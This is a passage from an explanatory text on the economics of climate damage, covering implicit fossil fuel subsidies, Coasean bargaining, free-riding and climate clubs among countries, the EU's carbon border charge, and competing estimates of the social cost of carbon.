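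The 44% does not measure how much profit companies would lose if they had to pay for their emissions, because they can pass some of the cost on to customers. When the town taxed its generators €20 per megawatt-hour, the price rose by €10, so customers paid half of the tax. Greenstone and colleagues say their data cannot divide responsibility between companies and customers. Counting only direct emissions also makes oil companies look cleaner, because the petrol that motorists burn is not included in any company's total.

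The Associated Press (2023) reported an example from the economist Paul Romer of how such figures can mislead. When he moved from New York to Boston, the moving van's emissions counted against the moving company, but the emissions from driving his books up himself counted against no company. If the figures put the moving company out of business, he would drive everything himself, and total emissions would stay the same.

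*Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025), by economists at the International Monetary Fund, makes a much broader estimate. It compares what people in 170 countries pay for fuel with an efficient price, which covers the cost of supply, the environmental damage and, for households, ordinary consumption tax. It counts any shortfall below the cost of supply as an explicit subsidy and the rest of the gap as an implicit subsidy. For 2024, it estimates explicit subsidies at $725 billion and implicit subsidies at $6.7 trillion, or 5.8% of the world's GDP.

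Climate damage, valued at $85 a tonne, accounts for about $2.4 trillion, or 32%, of the combined total. Local air pollution accounts for 39%, and traffic jams, accidents and other costs of driving for 16%. Burning a gigajoule of coal does about $8 of climate damage, yet in India and Indonesia that much coal costs less than $3.50 to supply. In 21 of the 25 countries for which Black and colleagues present detailed results, coal sells for less than half its efficient price.

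If every country raised fuel prices to the efficient level by 2035, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels would be an estimated 46% lower than under current policies. The environmental benefits would be worth an estimated 5% of world GDP, and the economic costs would be 1.8%. In the same estimates, removing only the explicit subsidies would cut emissions by 6%, partly because almost none of them go to coal.

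### The dispute over the word "subsidy"

The World Trade Organization defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government that benefits the recipient, a definition that unpriced damage does not fit. The commentator Sam Bowman responded to an earlier IMF estimate by writing that it was "rather Orwellian" to call a failure to tax something a subsidy (Timperley 2017, *The challenge of defining fossil fuel subsidies*). Nicholas Stern welcomed the same estimate for showing how much fossil fuels really cost.

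Rossetti, in *IMF's focus on pollution subsidies is misleading*, illustrates his objection to the IMF's method with a man who dumps his rubbish on his neighbour's drive. She pays $10 to get rid of the rubbish, which would have done $1,000 of environmental damage if it had leaked. Rossetti argues that most people would say she had subsidised him by $10, but the IMF would say $1,000. He also objects that the IMF ignores regulation, which has reduced American pollution without taxing it.

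As the rubbish example shows, the polluter saves the cost of avoiding the damage, which can be much smaller than the damage itself. But the neighbour in the example prevented the leak by paying for disposal, and no one does that for most carbon dioxide. If the rubbish does leak, $1,000 is the correct measure of the harm. The objection about regulation is weaker, because Black and colleagues use each country's own emission rates for local pollutants, so rules that clean up car exhausts or factory chimneys lower their estimate.

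The climate economist Gernot Wagner writes in *Not all fossil fuel subsidies are created equal* that unpriced damage may well count as a subsidy, depending on the definition. But the word can mislead, because governments aren't paying out the $6.7 trillion. A government can end an explicit subsidy by no longer paying it, while eliminating the implicit one would mostly require new taxes. Black and colleagues themselves suggest that readers who dislike "implicit subsidy" can call it underpriced environmental cost.

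### Cheap renewables and old coal plants

New renewable power is now usually cheaper than new fossil power, even without counting climate damage. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produce power for less than the cheapest new fossil alternative. Onshore wind cost an average of $33 per megawatt-hour and solar $44. A company deciding what to build can therefore often cut both its costs and its emissions by choosing renewables.

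The owner of an existing coal plant has already paid to build it, so closing it saves only the running costs, while a new solar farm has to cover its construction as well. *A global dataset for coal-to-renewables cost crossover analysis* (Loghmani, Fu and Wagner, 2026) compares the cost of keeping a coal-fired unit running with the full cost of new solar or onshore wind nearby, for 6,580 units at 2,384 plants in 73 countries. It also provides figures for batteries that can store four hours of power. Which option is cheaper depends on local sun and wind, and on interest rates. Most of a solar farm's cost comes at the start, so expensive loans can make it more expensive than running an old coal plant, even in a sunny country.

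Leaving climate damage unpriced can make coal more profitable than a cleaner source with a lower total cost. Suppose a coal unit costs $35 per megawatt-hour to run and new solar with batteries would cost $60, so the owner keeps burning coal. Coal power emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. At the IMF economists' figure of $85 a tonne, the true cost of running the unit is about $120 per megawatt-hour, twice that of the replacement.

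Many coal plants in the United States cost more to run than to replace with renewables, even without a carbon price. The research group Energy Innovation found that this was true of 62% of the country's coal capacity in its 2019 report and 72% in its 2021 report. Once it counted the incentives in the Inflation Reduction Act, the climate law of 2022, it found the same for 209 of 210 plants.

American coal generation rose by 13% in 2025. EconoFact's *The Costs of Continuing Coal-Fired Power in the United States* (2026) attributes the increase to winter temperatures and high gas prices. Utilities also keep old plants open to guard against shortages as demand grows, and the federal government has ordered at least six coal plants to stay open. The owner of one, in Michigan, has asked to recover $180 million in costs, which its customers would probably pay. A carbon price alone would not close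 a plant that the government has ordered to run.

Cheaper alternatives reduce the damage, but they don't necessarily reduce the waste from leaving it unpriced. Suppose solar power makes everyone in the town willing to pay €40 less for coal power, so demand falls to P = 60 − Q. The generators now sell 20 megawatt-hours at €40, and climate damage halves to €400 an hour. But the efficient quantity has fallen to 10, so the market still produces 10 megawatt-hours too many and wastes €100 an hour. The waste starts to shrink only when no buyer will pay €40, at which point the efficient amount of coal power is zero. It disappears when no one will pay even €20, the running cost of the cheapest plant.

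## Why bargaining and national self-interest do not fix it

When the town's generators ignore climate damage, society loses €100 an hour. The generators, their customers and the people harmed could all be better off if they agreed to cut output to the efficient level and shared the gain. But private parties almost never reach such an agreement over the climate, and governments find it hard to reach one for them.

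### Coase's argument

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) criticised the economists who had followed Pigou for assuming that if A harms B, the question is how to restrain A. He argued that the problem is reciprocal, because protecting B means harming A, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

Suppose smoke from a factory does €100 of damage a day to the laundry next door, and a filter would cost €60 a day. If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the factory installs the filter, since that is cheaper than paying €100 in compensation. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the laundry pays it between €60 and €100 a day to install the filter. The factory installs the filter in both cases, and the law only determines who pays for it.

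Suppose the laundry could avoid the damage by drying its washing indoors for €40 a day. If the factory has the right, the laundry buys the dryers. If the laundry has the right, the factory offers it a little over €40 a day to use them, which is cheaper than the filter. A tax of €100 a day on the smoke could lead to a worse result, because the factory might buy the filter, which costs €20 a day more than the dryers.

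The general result, called the Coase theorem, is that the parties reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, writes that Coase did not intend to offer a theorem, and used negotiated solutions as "little more than a convenient fiction" to expose what he saw as an equally fictional tradition. Coase himself called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic", so the failure of private bargaining over the climate does not refute him.

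### Billions of victims and no owner

If a power station emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and each tonne does €100 of harm, the damage is €500 million, or about 6 cents for each of the world's 8 billion people. Suppose the station could stop emitting for €200 million. If it has the right to emit, the victims need to contribute 2.5 cents each, and collecting the money would cost far more than that. Each person can also free-ride, keeping her 2.5 cents and enjoying the cooler climate if everyone else pays. If the victims instead have the right to block the emissions, the station needs permission from all 8 billion of them, and any one of them can refuse unless paid a huge sum.

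Many of the people climate change will harm haven't been born, so they can't make or accept an offer. A government could bargain for them, but its voters are alive now and would have to pay for the emission cuts. The economist William Nordhaus called this "temporal free-riding" in *Climate Clubs* (2015), because the present generation enjoys the benefits of high emissions while later generations bear the harm.

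There are also too many emitters to bargain with, including power stations, steelworks, farms and more than a billion vehicles. Paying one coal plant to close achieves little if its rivals expand, as happened when half the town's generator owners showed restraint. A farmer who loses a crop to drought also cannot trace the loss to any particular emitter.

Nobody has settled who owns the atmosphere. Countries have created ownership of some other shared resources. Iceland claimed the sea up to four miles from its coast in 1930, extended the claim in stages to 200 miles by 1975, and could then keep foreign boats away from its cod. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, notes that such claims brought most of the world's commercial fisheries under national control. But owning part of the sea would not help if the fish spread evenly through all of it, as carbon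 dioxide spreads through the air. Dividing up the right to emit would also mean deciding what each country deserves. If existing emitters received the right, a poor farmer who wanted them to emit less could offer only what little she has, however much she stood to lose.

Even clear rights would not be enough, because somebody has to enforce the bargain. If the factory takes the laundry's money and never installs the filter, the laundry can sue. Barrett argues that enforcement is the real difference between local and international problems, since no third party can force a sovereign country to keep its word.

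### Ten countries

Governments can at least reduce the number of negotiators from billions to about 200. Suppose the world consists of ten identical countries, each of which can cut its emissions or leave them as they are. Cutting costs a country €60 billion a year and gives every country, including the one that cuts, a benefit of €10 billion a year. Each cut therefore gives the world a total benefit of €100 billion a year.

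A country that cuts emissions alone pays 60 and receives 10, so it loses 50. If all ten cut, each pays 60 and receives 100, so each gains 40. But any country that then drops out saves 60 and loses only the 10 it received from its own cut.

| Other countries that cut | Gain from cutting | Gain from not cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 |
| 9 | 40 | 90 |

A country is better off by 50 if it doesn't cut, whatever the others do. If all ten governments follow this reasoning, nobody cuts, and each country gets 0 instead of the 40 it could have had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *William Nordhaus's Climate Club Proposal*, Bertram describes New Zealand's version of it. The country can keep waiting to see what others do while pointing out, correctly, that it is too small to save the planet on its own.

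Real governments can also choose to cut emissions a little. In Nordhaus's simplest model, a country that considers only its own interests charges its emitters a carbon price of

τ = θγ

where γ is the worldwide damage from one more tonne and θ is the country's share of the world economy. If a tonne does €100 of damage, each of ten equal countries charges €10, because the other €90 of damage happens abroad. Using the actual sizes of the world's economies, Nordhaus calculated that the average price would be about 12% of the efficient one. He thought this was a fair first approximation of climate policy in 2015.

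### Treaties that enforce themselves

Nobody can enforce a treaty from outside, so it lasts only if its members prefer to stay. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) used two models and found that these treaties do little good when many countries share the resource.

The ten countries could try to hold their treaty together by threatening that if one leaves, the other nine will stop cutting emissions too. The threat would work if countries believed it, because a country that left would get 0 instead of the 40 it gets by staying. But the remaining nine would still gain 30 each if they kept cutting, and they would lose that by carrying out the threat. A government that expects them to keep cutting will therefore leave.

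With these numbers, countries stop leaving the treaty once seven members remain. If there are eight members, one can leave and the other seven will keep cutting. If one of the seven leaves, the other six gain nothing by continuing, so they may as well stop, and the country that left gets 0 instead of 10. The treaty therefore ends up with seven members that gain 10 each and three outsiders that gain 70 each, and every country would rather be an outsider. The world gains 280, compared with 400 if every country cut.

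Cheaper cuts can make the treaty less effective. If a cut costs 12 instead of 60, cutting is worthwhile for just two countries acting together, so a third member can leave and the other two will still cut. Only two countries cut, and the world gains 176 out of a possible 880. Barrett calls it a "depressing result" that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would do the most good. Similarly, in Nordhaus's model, where countries choose how much to cut, only treaties with two or three members are stable. Ten equal countries split into five pairs, and the carbon price rises from a tenth of the efficient level to a fifth.

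Countries deal with each other year after year, and in theory they can sustain full cooperation by punishing any country that breaks the agreement, if they are patient enough. Barrett objects that this result assumes they can't renegotiate. After one country cheats, the others can agree to skip a punishment that would also hurt them. If every country expects this, the threat deters nobody, and with three or more countries full cooperation may be impossible.

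Barrett points out that every country may sign a treaty that requires little of anyone, in which case countries free-ride by making weak commitments. Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement, which lets each government set its own target. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada later withdrew. Nordhaus said in a lecture that "there were no penalties for dropping out" (IIASA, *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties*, 2014).

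### Climate clubs

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did have penalties. Its members agreed to ban trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Barrett credits this threat with deterring countries from staying out. When Russia later seemed likely to break the rules, an implicit threat to restrict its trade was enough to secure its compliance.

Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for the climate. Members of a "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price, say $25 a tonne, and each would decide how to implement it. They would also charge a uniform tariff of a few percent on all imports from non-members, regardless of the emissions from producing the goods.

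Suppose that each club member's tariff costs an outsider 9. A country that leaves a club of ten still saves 50, but now loses 81 in trade with the other nine, so it stays. A full club is therefore stable, but so is an empty one, which makes the club harder to start than to maintain. A country that expects six others to join would lose 54 by staying out, so it joins. One that expects only five to join would lose 45, less than the 50 it saves, so it stays out.

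In Nordhaus's simulations, the tariff also benefits the countries that impose it, which makes it easier to start a club. One example assumes that all other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off if the club had a 4% tariff. Of that $52.3 billion difference, $36.7 billion comes from the tariffs the United States would impose on countries still outside, a gain that would vanish once everybody joined. The other $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the tariffs it would face as an outsider, which would be enough on its own to make joining worthwhile.

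Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of target carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At a target of $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff achieved all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff achieved almost all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. With medium tariffs, so few regions joined at $100 that the average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target.

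Recent estimates of climate damage, such as the US government's $190 a tonne, are well above the prices at which the club worked. But Nordhaus used the costs of cutting emissions from around 2011, and clean power has since become much cheaper, which makes membership more attractive.

### Retaliation and fairness

Nordhaus assumed that countries outside the club would not retaliate against its tariff. If a large outsider did retaliate, and each member lost more from the outsider's tariffs than it gained from the club's, the members would want to drop the penalty and the threat would no longer be credible. Nordhaus proposed amending international trade law to allow the club's tariff and prohibit retaliation. But many of the countries that expect to face the tariff would have to approve the amendment, and they have little reason to.

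Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended separate, linked treaties for individual greenhouse gases. If a threat of restrictions is credible enough that every country joins the club, nobody has to carry it out, and trade is not damaged.

Tariffs on poor countries also raise a question of fairness. Barrett argued that sanctions are acceptable only against free-riders, and that some countries that damage the environment are not free-riders because they have no interest of their own in protecting it. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by paying developing countries' compliance costs. Nordhaus would exempt poor countries until they became middle-income. But he ruled out payments between members, because a majority could always propose a different division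 of the money that suited it better. If three countries share a surplus of 300 equally, for example, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80.

His exemption would not protect South Africa, a middle-income country that depends heavily on coal. In the simulations, South Africa was often worse off than with no club, because it faced either expensive emission cuts or the tariff. It joined in only 45% of the cases with a tariff, compared with 88% for Canada.

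### Commons without a central authority

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom doubted that people who share a resource need an outside power to coerce them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she collected cases in which users had made and enforced their own rules, sometimes for centuries. In Törbel, Switzerland, for example, villagers could send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine. In Alanya, Turkey, fishermen drew lots for fishing spots and moved along the coast each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones.

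Ostrom's evidence refutes the idea that people always overuse a shared resource unless a government or a private owner controls it. The lasting arrangements she found had clear boundaries, monitoring, and penalties that started small. These are much easier to organise among a few hundred neighbours who can count each other's cows than among 200 governments. The villagers and fishermen she studied also gained directly from their own rules, whereas most of the benefit from a country's emission cuts goes to foreigners.

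Ostrom recommended that cities, regions and countries act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty, partly because emission cuts often have local benefits. In the ten-country example, if closing coal plants also gives a country 55 in cleaner air, a cut that costs 60 brings it 65, and the country will make it even if no one else does. Local benefits are large in practice. The IMF economists estimate that local air pollution accounts for more of the unpriced cost of fossil fuels than climate damage does. Cheap clean technology can also lead a country to act alone, if it makes a cut cost less than the 10 the country gains in avoided climate damage.

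Many governments have priced carbon without a binding treaty. According to a report by the European Commission, some 80 carbon taxes and trading systems covered about 28% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. But the simple model of self-interest predicts low carbon prices rather than none, so the number of systems is only weak evidence against it.

### Carbon leakage

A country that acts first also risks pushing emissions abroad, which is called carbon leakage. This happens in two main ways. If European steelmakers pay for carbon dioxide and their rivals don't, customers may switch to imported steel. And if Europe burns less coal and oil, their world prices fall, so other countries burn more. In the ten-country example, if a fifth of each cut leaks, a country that cuts alone gets a benefit of 8 instead of 10, so its loss grows from 50 to 52.

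Researchers have found little leakage from European carbon pricing so far. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no evidence of it in trade in manufactured goods. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) tracked where multinational companies emitted carbon dioxide between 2007 and 2014, and found no sign that the companies had moved emissions out of Europe. Kyoto's targets may have caused more leakage. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2015) estimated that the targets increased the carbon embodied in imports from countries without targets by about 8%.

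Simulations generally predict some leakage. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) combined the results of 25 studies and found average leakage of 14% without a border charge and 6% with one. The European measurements come from years when carbon prices were low and heavy industry received most of its permits free, so we can learn little from them about what would happen if steelmakers had to pay a high price for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted.

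### The EU's border charge

The EU is phasing out those free permits, which it gave to industries exposed to foreign competition under its emissions trading system. To replace them, it created the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on the emissions from making certain imported goods. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) lists these goods as steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers began reporting emissions in October 2023. The charge took effect in January 2026 and will reach its full rate in 2034.

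Suppose that making a tonne of imported steel released two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that an EU permit costs €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. At the full rate, the importer owes €160, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid. The deduction covers only what the producer actually paid, after free permits, refunds and other compensation (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). If the producer's country charges €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide but gives the producer nine tenths of its permits free, the producer has paid €2 and the importer still owes €158. The EU recognises the carbon markets of China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom, among others.

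On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 more products from January 2028. These are lightly processed products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium. Without the extension, a manufacturer could avoid the charge by turning the metal into simple parts before shipping it. Both institutions still have to formally adopt the deal.

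The deal also includes an "emergency brake" that can suspend the charge if prices jump. Silva (2026), in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, reports that import prices would have to stay 62% above their five-year average for six months to trigger the suspension, which could last at most one year in ten. European makers of cars and farm machinery had asked for a slower extension. They fear that suppliers without verified emissions data will have to use the EU's default values, which may overstate the true emissions.

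Another aim of the deal is to limit resource shuffling, in which a producer sends its cleanest goods to Europe and sells the dirtier ones elsewhere. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), a report from the climate think tank Sandbag, estimates that if Chinese exports have average emissions for their industries, importers will owe about €1.4 billion a year once the full rate applies. If China sends its lowest-carbon products instead, importers will owe €303 million, and exporters will gain overall because the charge also raises prices in Europe. Flat steel exports covered by the charge are only 0.8% of China's flat steel production, so a few clean plants could supply nearly all of them without any change in the rest of the industry.

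### How other countries have responded

India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposes a carbon price on them unilaterally. According to *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), a chapter of the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, many critics think this is unfair to developing countries and limits their industrial growth. The dispute resurfaced at the COP30 climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, where countries called for talks on climate-related trade restrictions. The chapter adds that producers with cheap renewable power could gain an advantage in the European market if they can afford the investment.

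Britain has decided to introduce its own border charge. HMRC's *Draft legislation* (2026), published in November, deals with goods from countries whose carbon markets are linked to Britain's, and would exempt goods from the EU, the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

Unlike Nordhaus's club, the EU's charge applies only to the carbon in certain traded goods. Nordhaus expected such charges would do little to make other countries join, because most emissions come from things that are never exported. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a charge at Europe's border gives the owners of its coal plants almost no reason to close them. But the narrower charge is more credible, because the EU wants to collect it to protect its own industry. Fear of leakage made the Montreal Protocol's sanctions credible in much the same way.

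The deduction for carbon prices paid abroad may also have more influence than Nordhaus expected. If Turkish steelmakers must pay for their emissions anyway, Turkey's government would rather collect the money than leave it to the EU. Moreschi and Medinilla, in *CBAM turns inward*, write that this prospect has encouraged carbon pricing in Turkey, Brazil and China. The EU deducts a foreign carbon price only if it also applies to goods sold in the country that charges it, so a government cannot qualify by charging only its exporters.

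## The social cost of carbon

The EU's border charge follows the price of its permits, which depends partly on how many the EU issues. That price can be well above or below the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. A government that wants to charge for the damage itself, or to judge whether a rule on car exhausts is worth its cost, needs an estimate of the social cost of carbon. This is the present value, in money, of all the damage done by emitting one more tonne. In principle it covers every effect of the tonne, including good ones such as fewer deaths from cold. In practice every estimate is partial because data and models are limited, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's presentation *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon and Other Greenhouse Gases* (2024).

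### Adding up the damage

A tonne emitted today goes on causing damage for centuries. Let ΔDₜ be the extra damage it does t years from now, and let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists scale down future costs. The social cost of carbon is then

SCC = Σ ΔDₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

where the sum runs over every year from now until some distant date, often 2300. Suppose that a tonne does €3 of damage every year for 200 years. The damage adds up to €600, but at a discount rate of 2% its present value is only about €147, and the second century contributes just €18 of that.

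Nobody can observe the harm from a single tonne of carbon dioxide, so researchers estimate it by comparing two runs of a computer model. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) compares a run with projected emissions to one with an extra 100,000 tonnes of carbon in 2020, or about 370,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For each year up to 2300, it subtracts the damage in the first run from the damage in the second and divides the difference by the extra tonnes of carbon dioxide. It repeats this 10,000 times with different assumptions about growth, emissions, the climate and damage, and averages the results.

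### The DICE model

Economists call these integrated assessment models because they combine a simple model of the economy with a simple model of the climate. The best known is DICE, which Nordhaus began developing around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version. The calculation has four steps.

The first step projects population, output and emissions. If Y is world output, σ the emissions per unit of output, L the emissions from land use, and μ the share of emissions that climate policy prevents, then carbon dioxide emissions are

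E = (σY + L)(1 − μ)

Barrage and Nordhaus assume that σ falls by 1.5% a year at first, as technology improves. They put μ at about 5% today.

The second step estimates how much warming the emissions cause. Oceans and forests absorb part of the carbon dioxide, but the share they absorb shrinks as emissions accumulate. In a comparison of detailed carbon-cycle models, about 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. The warming effect rises with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so each doubling eventually adds about 3 °C.

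The third step puts a price on the warming. In DICE, a temperature rise of T degrees above the level of 1765 destroys a fraction Ω of world output:

Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

A damage function relates warming to lost economic output. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate a loss of 3.1% of output at 3 °C and 7.0% at 4.5 °C, which fits the function ψ₁T + ψ₂T² with ψ₁ = 0 and ψ₂ ≈ 0.0034, where T is warming in °C. Because damage rises with the square of warming, going from 1 °C to 2 °C costs about 1% of output, while going from 3 °C to 4 °C costs about 2.4%.

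The 3.1% has three parts. A survey of published studies gives 1.6%, but those studies generally omit extreme events, lost species and social unrest. Barrage and Nordhaus add 1% for tipping points, based on a separate study, and 0.5% for other omissions, based on their own judgement. The resulting coefficient is almost twice the one in the 2016 version.

The last step is discounting. The rate in DICE starts at 4.5% a year and declines over time. It is much higher than the 2% now common in other studies, so it gives less weight to damage in the distant future.

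Under current policies, DICE projects 3.6 °C of warming by 2100 and a social cost of carbon of $66 a tonne for emissions in 2020. The social cost rises to $175 by 2050 because the economy is larger by then and each further bit of warming does more harm. If every country instead follows the policy that maximises economic welfare, warming reaches 2.6 °C and the social cost for 2020 is $50 a tonne. The right Pigouvian tax for 2020 in the model would therefore have been $50 rather than $66.

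DICE may overstate warming under current policies, since the UN Environment Programme now expects 2.8 °C. The model also assumes that every country charges the same carbon price and that policies work perfectly, which makes cutting emissions look cheaper than it will be. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that this is unrealistic. They also write that the damage function is not well suited to warming of more than 4 °C, where there is very little evidence on damages. At 6 °C, the function gives a loss of only 12% of output, which about a few years of ordinary growth would make up.

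### Estimates built from deaths and crops

Rennert and colleagues replaced the single damage function with separate ones for four kinds of harm, most of them calculated country by country. Their average estimate was $185 a tonne, with a 5–95% range of $44 to $413. Deaths from heat and cold account for $90 of the average, agriculture for $84, the cost of heating and cooling buildings for $9, and sea-level rise for $2.

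The figure for agriculture could be anywhere from −$23 to $263, because carbon dioxide helps some crops grow and researchers are unsure how far that offsets the heat. The sea-level figure is small partly because the sea rises slowly, so most of the damage comes late and discounting shrinks it. It also depends on the assumption that people on each of more than 12,000 stretches of coast choose the cheapest combination of building defences, retreating inland and staying put. Governments often protect the wrong places or wait too long, which would make the damage larger.

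EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) used similar methods and averaged the results of three sets of damage estimates. Its central figure was $190 a tonne for emissions in 2020. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the 2020 figure as $120 at a discount rate of 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. At the central rate of 2%, it gives $230 for emissions in 2030 and $310 for 2050. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper, one of the reviewers, called the report "a huge advance".

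The close match between $185 and $190 is weaker confirmation than it seems. One of the EPA's three sets of damage estimates came from the model that Rennert and colleagues built with help from some EPA economists.

*How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (National Review, 2023) calls the EPA's result bizarre. The agency projected less than a third of the emissions up to 2300 that the government's previous analysis had, but about three times the damage per tonne. If damage rises faster than temperature, a tonne emitted into a cooler world should do less harm.

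That reasoning is correct but incomplete. It explains why the DICE figure falls from $66 to $50 under the best policy, but the EPA also changed other things. Rennert and colleagues showed how much such changes matter by updating the 2016 version of DICE in stages. Their calculation with the original version gave $44. New projections of growth and emissions, a new climate model and a 3% discount rate raised the figure to $59. New damage functions raised it to $80. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% raised it to $185, which accounted for about three quarters of the total increase.

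### Evidence from global temperature

Most studies of how heat affects economies compare a country's output in its unusually warm years with its output in other years. They find that a permanent rise of 1 °C lowers output by 1–3%. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026) used global average temperature instead and found a loss of more than 20%. It estimates the social cost of carbon at more than $1,200 a tonne, with a 95% range of $399 to $2,015.

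Bilal and Känzig identified years when the planet was warmer or cooler than its long-run trend, for example because of El Niño or a volcanic eruption, and tracked world output afterward. In data on 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, an unexpected rise in temperature, scaled up to 1 °C, lowered output per person by 14% after six years. Part of the extra warmth lasted several years, so they divided the total loss of output by the total extra warmth to estimate the effect of a permanent rise.

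The usual method misses this effect because it subtracts whatever happened to all countries in the same year. Researchers do this to avoid confusing the effects of heat with those of a worldwide recession, but it also removes anything that global warming does to all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig argue that this matters because droughts, storms and heavy rain depend more on ocean temperatures than on the temperature in any one country. In their estimates, extreme weather accounts for about half of the loss. When they repeated the analysis with local temperatures, their estimate of the social cost of carbon fell to $149.

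The main weakness of their method is that every country experiences the same global temperature in a given year. Data on 173 countries over 60 years therefore provide only 60 observations of global temperature. If something else slowed the world economy in the years after warm ones, the method could wrongly attribute the slowdown to the heat. Bilal and Känzig checked for this by controlling for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and by repeating the analysis with data on 43 countries that go back to 1860. The results hardly changed.

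They also have to assume that the effects of a large, permanent and expected change in temperature can be predicted from those of a brief, small and unexpected one. People who expect a hotter climate can change their crops, buildings and jobs, which would reduce the loss. Studies of local temperature have the same problem, but it matters more when the estimate is this large. In their main scenario, the planet warms by another 2 °C by 2100 and output per person is 53% lower than it would have been. If incomes would otherwise grow by 2% a year, people in 2100 would be about twice as rich as people today instead of four and a half times as rich. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, places the study at the upper end of current estimates and notes that using global temperature loses regional detail.

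If Bilal and Känzig are right, the free-rider problem between countries is smaller than Nordhaus thought. For a country that bears 15% of the world's damage, cutting a tonne of emissions saves about $22 if the social cost of carbon is $149 a tonne, but $180 if it is $1,200. Emission cuts cost $80 a tonne on average in a study they cite, so at the higher figure the country would gain from cutting its emissions even if no other country cut theirs.

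Another very high estimate of damage proved unreliable. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz estimated in *Nature* that past emissions and those already on the way would lower world income by 19% within 26 years, compared with a world without climate change. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and regulators, used their work in its latest climate scenarios. Other researchers then found that faulty data for Uzbekistan in the late 1990s strongly affected the results. When they left Uzbekistan out, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%.

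When Kotz and his colleagues corrected the data and accounted for neighbouring regions tending to have similar weather, the range for their mid-century estimate widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. They considered the changes too large for a correction and retracted the paper in December 2025. The retraction undermined the damage estimates in the central banks' scenarios but did not affect the social cost figures above, none of which relied on the paper.

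Researchers are still finding simpler errors in how they describe a warmer climate. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a working paper from November 2026, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner examine the common shortcut of adding a year's average warming to every day of that year. In much of Europe, North America and northern Asia, summers are warming faster than the yearly average, and extra heat does more harm in summer. Using data on 1,659 regions, they find that the shortcut misses 0.052 percentage points of lost growth a year by mid-century, or about 16% of the damage it does capture. Over 25 years, the missed losses would make the world economy about 1.3% smaller. Nearer the Arctic, where winters are warming fastest, the shortcut overstates the damage. Using each month's average warming instead removes the error worldwide.

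### Why the estimates differ

*Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. The average was $132 a tonne with the most extreme values removed, but the median was $39, because a few studies with very high estimates raised the average.

Moore and colleagues then surveyed the people who had written those studies. On average, the 48 who completed the survey believed that the figure in the literature was $60 and that the true figure was $142. They said that most models left out important kinds of damage and used discount rates that were too high. Moore and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model to predict a study's estimate from 31 of its features. For studies with the features that experts preferred, the model's predictions averaged $283.

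| Estimate | Discounting | Dollars per tonne | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus, current policies | 4.5% at first, then falling | 66 | none given |
| Rennert and colleagues | 2% at first | 185 | 44–413 |
| EPA | 2% at first | 190 | 120–340, depending on the discount rate |
| Moore and colleagues | rates preferred by experts | 283 | 32–874 |
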